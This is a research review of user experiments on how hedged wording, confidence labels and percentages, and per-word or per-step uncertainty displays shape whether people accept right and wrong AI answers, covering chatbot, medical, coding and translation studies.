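Yet the first-person group as a whole was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the group with plain answers (d' of 1.24 against 0.76). The hedges were random, so they can't have supplied the information people needed to do this. It must have come from closer reading or from other sources. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with every answer, since the first-person group accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong answers (56%) than the plain group (67%). This explanation is tentative,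 because Kim and colleagues describe their split by right and wrong answers as exploratory, and each person saw only four right and four wrong answers.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim and colleagues cite earlier persuasion research, in which first-person messages engaged people more, to explain why "I'm not sure" had the stronger effect. Their participants also interpreted the first-person and impersonal wordings differently. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group cited the system's limits, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question (52% compared with 41%).

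Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear" lowered agreement with the answers they introduced from 85% to 71%. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" had a smaller effect, lowering agreement from 80% to 73%, but only they reduced people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers". Perhaps first-person hedges made people doubt the system, and so all its answers, whereas impersonal hedges made them doubt only the answer being given. The experiment did not test this explanation.

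The case for first-person hedges is also weaker than it looks. Only first-person hedges differed significantly from plain answers, but this does not show that they differ from impersonal hedges. When Kim and colleagues compared the two directly, they found a significant difference only in willingness to use the system, and none in agreement or accuracy.

### Hedges matched to the model's confidence

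Steyvers and colleagues studied how much of a model's confidence its answers convey to readers. They measured that confidence from token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, they used the probability of the letter the model chose. For short trivia answers from GPT-4o mini, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true". UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

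The 301 participants never saw the model's confidence. Each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the calibration error of these estimates and that of the model's confidence. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between their AUROCs, which measure how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

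In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, the researchers prompted the models to begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and 179 people read these explanations. The "matched" column covers the cases where the opening phrase agreed with the model's confidence.

| | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary wording | People, matched wording | Gap before and after |
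|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.160 → 0.046 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.137 → 0.071 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.024 → −0.030 |
| **AUROC (higher is better)** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.162 → 0.057 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.144 → 0.094 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.188 → 0.092 |

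With ordinary wording, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities separated them fairly well. Matching the wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two thirds of that gap. For GPT-4o mini, it also reduced people's calibration error to below the model's own.

No participant used a chatbot whose wording followed its confidence. In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording independently of the model's confidence, then afterwards kept only the estimates where the wording matched the confidence under a simple rule. For GPT-3.5, the rule required "not sure" up to a confidence of 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75 and "sure" above that.

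They chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which probably exaggerates the gains. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUROC was 0.649 and calibration error 0.203. Both are still better than with ordinary wording, but the improvement is only a little over half of that in the table. On the other hand, people who saw "I am not sure" on many answers the model was confident about had little reason to take the phrase seriously. A product that used it consistently might do better.

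The prompts could also change the content of an explanation as well as its tone. On one question, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts share the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the researchers prompted it for a short explanation of why it was not sure, the output included an argument that the velocities might differ and ended with another option. A reader of that text would have doubted the answer because of the argument as well as the hedge. In a third experiment, with 81 people, the researchers instead had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite their original explanations with more or less certainty. The AUROCs were similar, at 0.678 and 0.689, so the result does not depend on one style of prompt.

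Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. They could often tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one, whereas participants in Kim and colleagues' study could search for one.

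### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest versions had no explanation, only the answer and the phrase about certainty. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none.

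Long explanations did not help readers find errors. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no difference by about four to one. Adding three paragraphs of reasoning to a hedged answer could therefore weaken the hedge's effect without giving the reader better grounds for accepting the answer.

Both of these AUROCs cover all the answers in the second experiment, including those whose wording contradicted the model's confidence. They are below the 0.59 to 0.60 that people reached with ordinary wording, which suggests that arbitrary hedges can obscure the little that people would otherwise notice. However, the comparison is between different groups of participants.

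### The value of a hedge depends on where it goes

Kim and colleagues' design shows how hedged wording itself affects readers, but not whether a model's confidence is useful to them, because the hedges didn't depend on that confidence. Only Steyvers and colleagues' study tests this, because it tied the wording to a real signal of the model's confidence. However, they adjusted the wording after the model had answered, and they measured people's beliefs in a setting that gave them little chance to act on those beliefs. Both studies used English and participants in the United States, and the researchers chose questions that the AI answered correctly only 50–63% of the time.

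A newer experiment combines parts of both designs. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 picks and places it. The 210 participants read the exchange, usually without seeing the board, and decided whether to accept the move. In three of the five groups, the model's message described the piece it had placed. The first of these groups saw no hedges. The second saw hedges on about half of the wrong moves and on none of the right ones, which was possible because the researchers knew which moves were wrong. The third saw the same hedges wherever the model's own uncertainty was high.

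| | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| Hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 |
| Hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 |

Hedges on wrong moves worked well, but hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did more harm than good because they put people off many more right moves than wrong ones. This appears to contradict Steyvers and colleagues, who used a much more informative signal. Their token probabilities separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while GPT-4.1's stated confidence here did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50. Newer models may not solve the problem in this game, since the uncertainty of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 predicted their own wrong moves with AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.66. The participants also judged recordings, so they stated what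 they would do without seeing the results.

When a model confidently repeats an error, wording that matches its confidence would produce "I am sure that the architect was Giancarlo Fabbroni", which may be worse than "The architect was Giancarlo Fabbroni".

### Does hedging just lower confidence in everything?

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges significantly raised accuracy, from 64% to 73%. Poelitz and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as an example of hedging that reduced acceptance "without improving accuracy". The objection that hedges lower people's trust in the system in general without helping them find its errors better fits the comparison of hedged and unhedged answers, where the hedges mainly changed the response criterion.

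Park and colleagues found little sign of a general loss of trust. They showed each of 800 people one explanation for a moral verdict about an image, randomly assigning hedged, neutral or confident wording, and planted errors in some explanations. People reported an error in 50% of hedged explanations, 47% of neutral ones and 41% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust barely changed. Confident wording clearly reduced error reports, but the small difference between hedged and neutral wording could be due to chance.

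These figures also do not show that people became better at finding errors. They seem to include explanations without errors, since people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations on average. A confident tone may simply make people less willing to report a problem, whether or not there is one.

The strongest evidence against the objection comes from another version of the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues. The chatbot hedged only when it was wrong, and players saw the result after each of 50 rounds, so they had time to learn what the hedges meant. They soon relied on about 99% of the confident answers and 1% of the hedged ones. No real model could hedge this accurately, but the result shows that people can doubt hedged answers without losing trust in the rest.

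In two further versions, the chatbot's wording conveyed the wrong level of confidence for some answers in the first 20 rounds. When it hedged five right answers, players made good decisions in 66% of the faulty rounds and 98% of the later ones, when the wording was accurate again. When it gave five wrong answers with confidence, they made good decisions in 76% of rounds at first and 86% later. Unnecessary hedges harmed decisions while they lasted, but misplaced confidence did more lasting harm. Each version had only 25 players, so the exact figures are uncertain. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), research on human speakers similarly finds that confident speakers lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while hedged statements build more resilient trust.

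How often a system hedges also affects how people interpret its other phrases. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play the game with several chatbots. Players relied less on moderately confident phrases such as "I believe it's" when the chatbot usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. Making a model hedge more often may therefore lead people to rely more on its moderately confident phrases, even if its answers are no more accurate than before.

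## Confidence labels and percentages: a test on 5,151 people

A product can add a label or a percentage under an answer without changing how the model writes. Warren and colleagues studied such displays in 2025. They interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000, and then ran an experiment with 5,151 adults. All participants were in the United States. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which runs its own chatbot.

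### What "85% confident" means to users

The interviewees were 16 to 29 years old and used AI every week or every day. They looked at mock-ups of a phone chat about a medicine's side effects, in which one answer was marked as high confidence and the next as low. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. But together they interpreted the percentages in at least five ways, each of which would lead a user to a different conclusion.

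| Reading of "85% confident" | What a user could conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | About 15 in 100 answers like this one are wrong |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Part of this answer is certainly wrong |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | Most of the answer is as reliable as the source |
| Sources largely agree with the answer | The answer is wrong only if many sources are |
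| The system has already checked the answer | Checking it again is unnecessary |

The last reading is the most worrying. One interviewee said of a very confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". But calculating a score from token probabilities involves no checking. Another interviewee wanted to use the score to decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is closer to what a designer would hope for. The interviews with eight young people show that these readings exist, but not how common each one is.

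People also misread percentages in weather forecasts. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that phrase means. Forecasters mean that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose this meaning, but in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time. A few people thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, which resembles the belief that a chatbot's percentage measures agreement among sources.

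Gigerenzer and colleagues trace the confusion to a missing *reference class*, the set of cases that the percentage counts, and recommend stating it. A chatbot with calibrated scores could say, "Of every 100 answers we mark 85%, about 85 are right." But an explanation may not be enough. Some Italian websites warned readers against the wrong interpretations, yet most people in Milan still chose one of them. People who had lived with percentage forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the forecasters' meaning (r = 0.2).

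A misreading doesn't always change what people do. People who chose the forecasters' meaning would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area. Most misreadings of a chatbot's score could be similarly harmless, since a higher number is more reassuring under all of them. But a user who believes the system has already checked the answer has a reason not to check it herself.

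### Few people ask a chatbot how sure it is

Warren and colleagues surveyed adults who used an AI system at least once a month. Most said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health (79%), legal matters (77%) or financial planning (72%). Fewer (59%) said so about everyday needs such as recipes.

Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots were the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for information online, reviewed the chatbot's sources or read what other internet users had written. Only 39 of the 1,000 said they never verified answers, and only 14 said they always did.

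People might still use a score shown on the screen. Asking for one takes an extra message, and some users may never have thought to do it. The survey also relies on people's own accounts of their checking, which may be unreliable, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedging.

### One screenshot for each person

Each person saw a single screenshot of a phone chat. In one, a user asks for the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 N on a frictionless surface. The correct reply states Newton's second law, lists the force and the mass, and divides 4 by 2 to get 2 metres per second squared. The wrong version misstates the law and multiplies the two numbers to get 8. Below the reply, some people saw a confidence of 85% and others 30%, with either version.

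Participants had to study the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and could not return to it. They then rated their impression of the chatbot, their trust in its responses, whether it gave them enough information to judge the answer, and the answer's accuracy. On the next screen, they saw the correct answer and whether the chatbot had been right, and they rated their impression and trust again.

The percentage was one of six displays:

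- no indicator;
- a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label, with a "Learn more" link;
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- icons for sources;
- icons for sources, with a confident or doubtful phrase in the reply itself.

The doubtful phrase for the physics question was "There may be disagreement in the math world", an odd remark about Newton's second law. The other two topics were caring for a snake plant and the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong advice for the snake plant was to water it every day and keep it in direct sunlight. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

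Four of the displays came in a high and a low version, which makes ten displays. Each appeared with a right and a wrong answer on each of three topics, for a total of 60 screenshots. An average of about 86 people saw each screenshot.

### The label mattered about as much as the truth

These are the average accuracy ratings from the roughly 4,100 people who saw a confidence signal. On the five-point scale, 3 means "partially accurate" and 4 means "mostly accurate".

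| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Right answer | 3.773 |
| Wrong answer | 3.618 |

A high-confidence signal raised the rating by about 0.15 points, almost exactly as much as a correct answer did. Both differences are statistically very clear because there were so many participants, but each explains less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

The average wrong answer still scored closer to "mostly accurate" than to "partially accurate". If the ratings follow bell curves, they separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

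Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between confidence and correctness, that is, no sign that a label had a different effect on right answers than on wrong ones. If the two effects add up, the published averages imply roughly these ratings for the four combinations.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| Wrong answer | 3.69 | 3.54 |

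If a product always gave wrong answers a high-confidence signal and right answers a low-confidence one, the two would therefore seem about equally accurate. If it always did the opposite, the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers would double to about 0.31 points, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.59.

These estimates are rough. Each combination had about 1,000 people, too few to reliably detect a difference of a tenth of a point. The study could therefore have missed a modest interaction, in which a label has somewhat more influence on wrong answers than on right ones, or the reverse.

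### Small differences between displays

The type of display explained only about 0.2% of the variation in accuracy ratings. Source icons had the highest average rating (3.79), and the percentage and the chat bubble had the lowest (both 3.66). No two displays differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. Initial trust was slightly but significantly lower with percentages than with confidence labels or source icons, even though most interviewees had said they preferred percentages.

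These results do not show that source icons are the best detection aid. Half of the people who saw a percentage saw 30%, which lowered the average rating, whereas the plain source icons had no low-confidence version. A useful display would widen the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers, and Warren and colleagues found no significant evidence that any display did this.

People rated medical answers as less accurate (3.60) than gardening (3.73) or physics answers (3.75). Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence signals also had less effect on medical answers, but they found no significant interaction between confidence and topic in the accuracy ratings. Each topic had only one question, so the lower ratings may be due to the specific medical question, which was about labetalol, rather than to medical topics in general. Every version of the labetalol answer also advised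 readers to consult a healthcare professional, while the gardening and physics answers had no such general warning.

### What changed when people learned the truth

Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot only 0.08 standard deviations more after a right answer than after a wrong one. Afterwards, the difference was 1.94 standard deviations. Among people who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. The type of display no longer had a significant effect.

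This is weak evidence against labels, because labels are meant to help people before they know the truth. A real user who reads that labetalol starts at 500 mg doesn't get a second screen with the correct dose.

Trust fell more on average after a high-confidence signal (0.57 points) than after a low one (0.41). This may be partly because high confidence had raised people's trust to begin with, so it had further to fall. Warren and colleagues argue that products may do better to understate confidence, since trust dropped more sharply when a wrong answer had a high-confidence signal than when a right answer had a low one. But trust generally rose when people learned that the answer was right, so this comparison mostly reflects the difference between right and wrong answers. It also ignores the risk that understating confidence may lead users to reject right answers or waste time checking them.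 The trivia game by Zhou and colleagues supports caution better because it measured decisions.

### From ratings to decisions

Warren and colleagues assigned the confidence signals regardless of whether the answers were right, so every signal was in effect a sham aid, like the random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The ratings therefore measure how much people rely on a label they have no particular reason to believe.

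These results can't show whether an accurate label improves decisions. No group saw signals that tended to be right, and each participant saw only one screenshot, so nobody could have learned whether to believe the signals. The screenshots were static, so people couldn't open the "Learn more" link or a source. Participants also made no decisions, so we don't know how they would have acted on their ratings. Someone who lowers her rating of a dose from 3.77 to 3.62 might still take it, or she might call a pharmacist.

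Participants did have to make a decision in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, with an AI system's verdict and its percentage certainty, and balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts. Participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The researchers first planned to ask whether each claim was true, but in trial sessions people often just read the supporting documents and ignored the AI. The final question made participants judge the AI's verdict, as a test of a confidence score must.

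Misleading percentages can change decisions as well as ratings. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify the city in a photograph, see an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then answer again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

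| Average stated confidence | Main effect on reliance, compared with the 70% group | Gain in accuracy from the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | More mistaken rejection of right advice (83% against 73%) | 6.5 points |
| 70% | – | 11.9 points |
| 80% | More mistaken acceptance of wrong advice (41% against 28%) | 7.2 points |

Only about a quarter of the people in the 60% and 80% groups noticed that the percentages were too low or too high. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people about the bias and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three quarters then noticed the bias, but they also became more distrustful of the AI's advice, and their results did not improve significantly. Every group saw percentages, so the study shows that badly calibrated scores do harm, but not whether good ones are better than none. The tasks also used photographs, and people may have a stronger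 first impression of a photograph than of a question about a drug dose.

### Informative scores and random ones

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model's confidence scores on users, with random scores for comparison. The 181 participants, about 20 for each version of the study, each answered 60 multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. The screen highlighted the answer chosen by Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, and participants got feedback after every question.

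The conference slides by Kapoor and colleagues show three kinds of confidence score:

- a "zero-shot" score, the probability the model gives to its answer being correct when asked, without any extra training;
- a "fine-tuned" score, from a classifier that the researchers trained on answers already graded as right or wrong;
- a random score, drawn evenly from 0 to 100%.

Other participants saw the model's answers without a score, or had no model to help them.

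The zero-shot scores were mostly close together, so people could learn little from them. With the fine-tuned scores, people agreed with the model more often when the score was high and less often when it was low. With random scores, their agreement generally didn't depend on the score.

This last result differs from that of Warren and colleagues, whose participants were slightly influenced by uninformative signals. The most likely explanation is feedback, since people who see a 90% answer turn out wrong and a 10% answer turn out right soon have reason to ignore the numbers. A single screenshot gives them no such evidence. The groups of about 20 were also too small to rule out an effect as small as the one Warren and colleagues found.

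The comparison with random scores may not show that people used the informative scores. An informative score tends to be higher on questions that the model gets right, and people may be able to answer many of these themselves. They would then agree with the model more often at high scores even if they never looked at the number. Random scores have no such link to the questions. A stricter comparison would measure how much agreement rose with the fine-tuned score among people who saw no scores. If agreement rose more among people who did see it, the difference could be attributed to the display.

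Participants' comments suggest that at least some did use the numbers. Several said they became sceptical or worked through the question themselves when the score was below a cut-off of 40%, 45% or 50%. One participant reported relying on the AI regardless of its score when they had no idea of the answer.

Average accuracy was about the same with all three kinds of score. Kapoor and colleagues report that the scores mainly helped the weakest performers, and that performance differed most between people with and without the model. They call the study preliminary.

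The quiz format may help explain why better confidence scores didn't raise average accuracy. On a question with four options, a guess is right 25% of the time. If the model's answer has a well-calibrated confidence of 35%, a person who knows nothing about the subject should still choose it, so the low score gives her no reason to change her answer. In ordinary use, she could respond to the same score by looking the answer up. In a quiz, the score can improve her result only when she has some knowledge of the subject and must choose between her own answer and the model's.

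Feedback after every question is also rare outside experiments. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this feedback lets people judge the model's reliability without scores, so scores might matter more in practice. But without feedback, users also have a harder time finding out whether the scores are reliable.

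## Uncertainty shown per word, per step or per answer

A single uncertainty percentage covers a whole answer, which may contain a dozen claims with only one wrong. Showing uncertainty for each word or each step of the argument might help users find the error, or it might only give them more to read. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested all three levels of detail on the same answers in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*.

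### How the three displays worked

The experiment had 192 participants in the United States. Most had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drug spironolactone for acne. For each question, they saw an AI answer with a list of sources, and could open the links or search the web before deciding. The eight answers, four of them wrong, were generated by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is now old.

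One group of 48 saw the answers alone. Three other groups of 48 saw the same text with one of these displays:

- **Per answer:** The model stated its uncertainty about the whole answer as a percentage. A bar under the text showed the figure in red.
- **Per step:** The model divided its answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, and rated each one. Participants saw a diagram that linked the claim to its arguments, with a percentage on each.
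- **Per word:** The researchers calculated each word's uncertainty from its token probabilities and shaded uncertain words red. Participants could point at a word to see its percentage, or move a slider to hide the shading on less uncertain words.

The per-word score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the word's token probabilities, so a word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has an uncertainty of 40%.

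The per-step scores use a method from *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024). As *MArgE* (2025) explains, a formula combines each argument's own score with the strength of the arguments that support or attack it, ending with the central claim. The model writes and rates all these arguments itself, so a false argument that it rates highly can make a false claim look stronger.

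The displays therefore differ in more than their level of detail. One uses token probabilities and the other two use the model's own ratings, and a diagram takes more effort to read than a bar. The researchers accepted these differences because each level of detail has its own usual method. The study compares three realistic designs, but it can't show how much of any difference in results is due to the level of detail alone.

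### More acceptance, but little sign of better judgement

The paper reports two slightly different sets of acceptance rates. The table uses the set from the main text of the results, and d' and c are calculated from those rates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 | 65.7% |
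| Per word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.69 | 64.8% |
| Per step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | −0.48 | 64.6% |
| Per answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | −0.43 | 61.7% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Only the per-word display significantly changed how often people agreed with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0% overall. It raised acceptance of right answers by 5.9 percentage points and of wrong answers by 5.6, so it mainly made people more likely to accept an answer, whether right or wrong. Its slightly higher d' is weak evidence of better judgement, because the paper's other set of rates gives a d' of 0.97 with the per-word display and 0.99 without any display.

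The per-answer display had the lowest d', a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, because people who saw it accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones. But Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant interaction between display and answer correctness, so they could not show that any display changed how well people told the two apart.

With 48 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit or a real harm. Each group made only 192 decisions about right answers and 192 about wrong ones. Even if these decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the per-answer display's effect on d' would run from a fall of about 0.7 to a rise of about 0.1.

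### People made little use of an informative score

The poor result for the per-answer display is surprising, because its scores helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right answers had 52%, 21% and 7%. If each of these wrong answers is paired with each of these right ones, the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 pairs.

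High uncertainty is also easier to act on with a yes-or-no question than with the four-option quiz used by Kapoor and colleagues. If an answer really has an 87% chance of being wrong, the opposite answer has an 87% chance of being right. A participant who reversed every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have got five of these seven questions right (71%), compared with the group's average of 62% on all eight. Seven answers are too few to show that the scores are generally reliable, but the participants could have done better by following them.

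They had little reason to do so. Nobody told them how the model calculated the percentage, which one participant complained about, and they got no feedback to help them learn whether a high figure meant a wrong answer. The scores did make people less confident in their own final answers. Their average confidence was 4.09 out of 5, compared with 4.25 in the group without a display.

Per-word shading may have had the opposite effect because it leaves most of an answer unmarked and so, the researchers suggest, gives "local reassurance". Token probabilities are also a poor guide to this kind of error. The wrong answer about spironolactone repeats the question's phrase "an FDA-approved drug for treating acne". Once the model is answering yes, those words are easy to predict, so they probably get little shading even though the claim is false.

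Some participants used the shading as an "attention guide", while others called it "visual noise". In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), 52.9% of participants preferred colouring by phrase and 26.9% by word.

### When a display replaces outside checking

People who saw the per-step diagram accepted right and wrong answers about as often as people without a display, but they checked the answers less. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Both drops were significant. One participant explained that the tool had already summarised "all key information".

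Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. But the same model produced the answer, the arguments and the scores, so the diagram isn't an independent check. If the model is confidently wrong, its arguments are likely to support the error.

The drop in checking did not lead people to accept more wrong answers in this experiment. The diagram may have helped them as much as the links would have. The links and searches may also have been of little help. Some links were broken, and one participant who reported checking carefully online got only half of the questions right.

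In other cases, a link could have settled the question. One source listed under the wrong answer about spironolactone was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". "Off-label" means that the regulator has not approved the drug for that use, so the title alone contradicted the answer.

The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper also reports click rates for the per-step group of 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which can't average 31.8%. All three figures are well below the rate without a display. The group also searched more often when the answer was wrong (33.9%) than when it was right (15.7%), so its remaining checks were fairly well targeted.

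A display that shows no uncertainty can also discourage careful reading. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) used matching colours to link facts in a question to the places where the model's answer used them. In the study, 63 students had up to two minutes to judge each answer to an arithmetic or reading question. The colours cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds and raised the share of right answers that students accepted from 79% to 84%, but lowered the share of wrong answers they caught from 72% to 55%. Their d', a measure of how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones, fell from 1.39 to 1.14. At these rates, the colours would increase the share of correct decisions only if the model were right more than about 75% of the time.

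### Marking the code that needs editing

Marking single words makes more sense when the user can fix them one at a time. Programmers often fix AI-written code this way, since changing one character can make a program work. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing which parts of the code to mark.

The study's 30 programmers all worked for one large technology company. They had up to ten minutes for each of three short Python tasks, starting from flawed code that OpenAI's Codex model had written in 2022. Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on low-probability tokens, and one with highlights on the tokens most likely to need editing.

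The researchers chose the tokens in the last group by having six other programmers correct each piece of code beforehand, then marking every token that at least four of them had changed. They set the probability threshold so that both methods marked almost the same amount of code (203 and 205 characters).

In one task, the code was meant to convert a number to base 7 but added an extra "0" to every result. The edit-based method marked only that "0", while the probability-based method marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

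| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Same tokens changed when not highlighted | – | 23.2% | 46.5% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

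With edit-based highlights, programmers were significantly faster than with probability-based ones and added significantly less code than with none. The time saved compared with no highlights was only marginally significant, and the number of tests passed did not differ significantly. Probability-based highlights did no better than no highlights on any measure.

The last two rows on edited tokens show that people did not simply change whatever was marked. Highlighting the tokens likely to need editing raised the share people edited by 18 percentage points, compared with only three for highlighting low-probability tokens. A token can have a low probability because several variable names would work, in which case a programmer has no reason to change the one the model chose.

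This was close to a test of a perfect aid, because the researchers had built the highlights from other people's corrections to the same code. The highlights could still mislead. In the base 7 task, deleting the highlighted "0" was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still didn't handle one special case. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted this version, a similar share to the other groups, but they did so sooner on average. Highlights can't mark missing code, and several participants assumed that unmarked code was correct.

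The programmers also disliked the idea of a single score for the whole program. "If it is not 100 percent correct, we still need to debug it, right?" one asked. Some suggested marking lines or blocks instead. A programmer has to find the faulty part, whereas the participants answering medical questions had to accept or reject a single conclusion. In principle, an informative score for the whole answer is better suited to accepting or rejecting a conclusion than a score for each word.

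### Predicting edits without the answers

A product won't have earlier corrections to the same code, so it needs a detector that predicts which parts will need correcting. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, used stronger models to make the smallest repair they could find to each faulty program, then tested how well different signals predicted which tokens and lines were repaired. Token probabilities had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.61, while classifiers trained on a model's internal states reached 0.74 to 0.83.

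The classifiers did much worse on functions from real software projects, which were absent from the training data, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.66. The large benefit that Vasconcelos and colleagues found in targeted edits may therefore be hard to reproduce in a product. Looking only at the least certain parts of a program doesn't solve the problem either. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examined the tenth of tokens with the lowest confidence scores in each program and found that, for two models on one benchmark, these scores were higher in incorrect programs than in correct ones.

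Another approach is to mark choices that matter to the user, whether or not the model is unsure of them. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to rate how much each alternative token would change the program. The tool marked a choice of password-scrambling method, for example, but not a choice of variable name, and it listed the alternatives and explained how they differed. In a study, 18 programmers wrote code with significantly fewer security flaws using this tool than using an ordinary assistant. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the highlights rather than from the alternatives and explanations.

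### Professional translators and longer texts

Translators who correct machine translations also edit word by word, so highlights should suit them. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 professionals. One group saw no highlights, two saw highlights from automatic detectors, and one saw highlights on words that at least two of three other translators had changed. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than those without.

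The highlights based on human corrections were only modestly better than the automatic ones, so a more accurate detector would probably not have helped much. The translators' habits mattered more, as those working into Italian changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12–16% with them, while those working into Dutch changed 14% without and 9–11% with. Only three translators used each display in each language, so these differences may partly reflect individuals. Most translators said that the highlights did not help them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results on planted errors suggest that they did.

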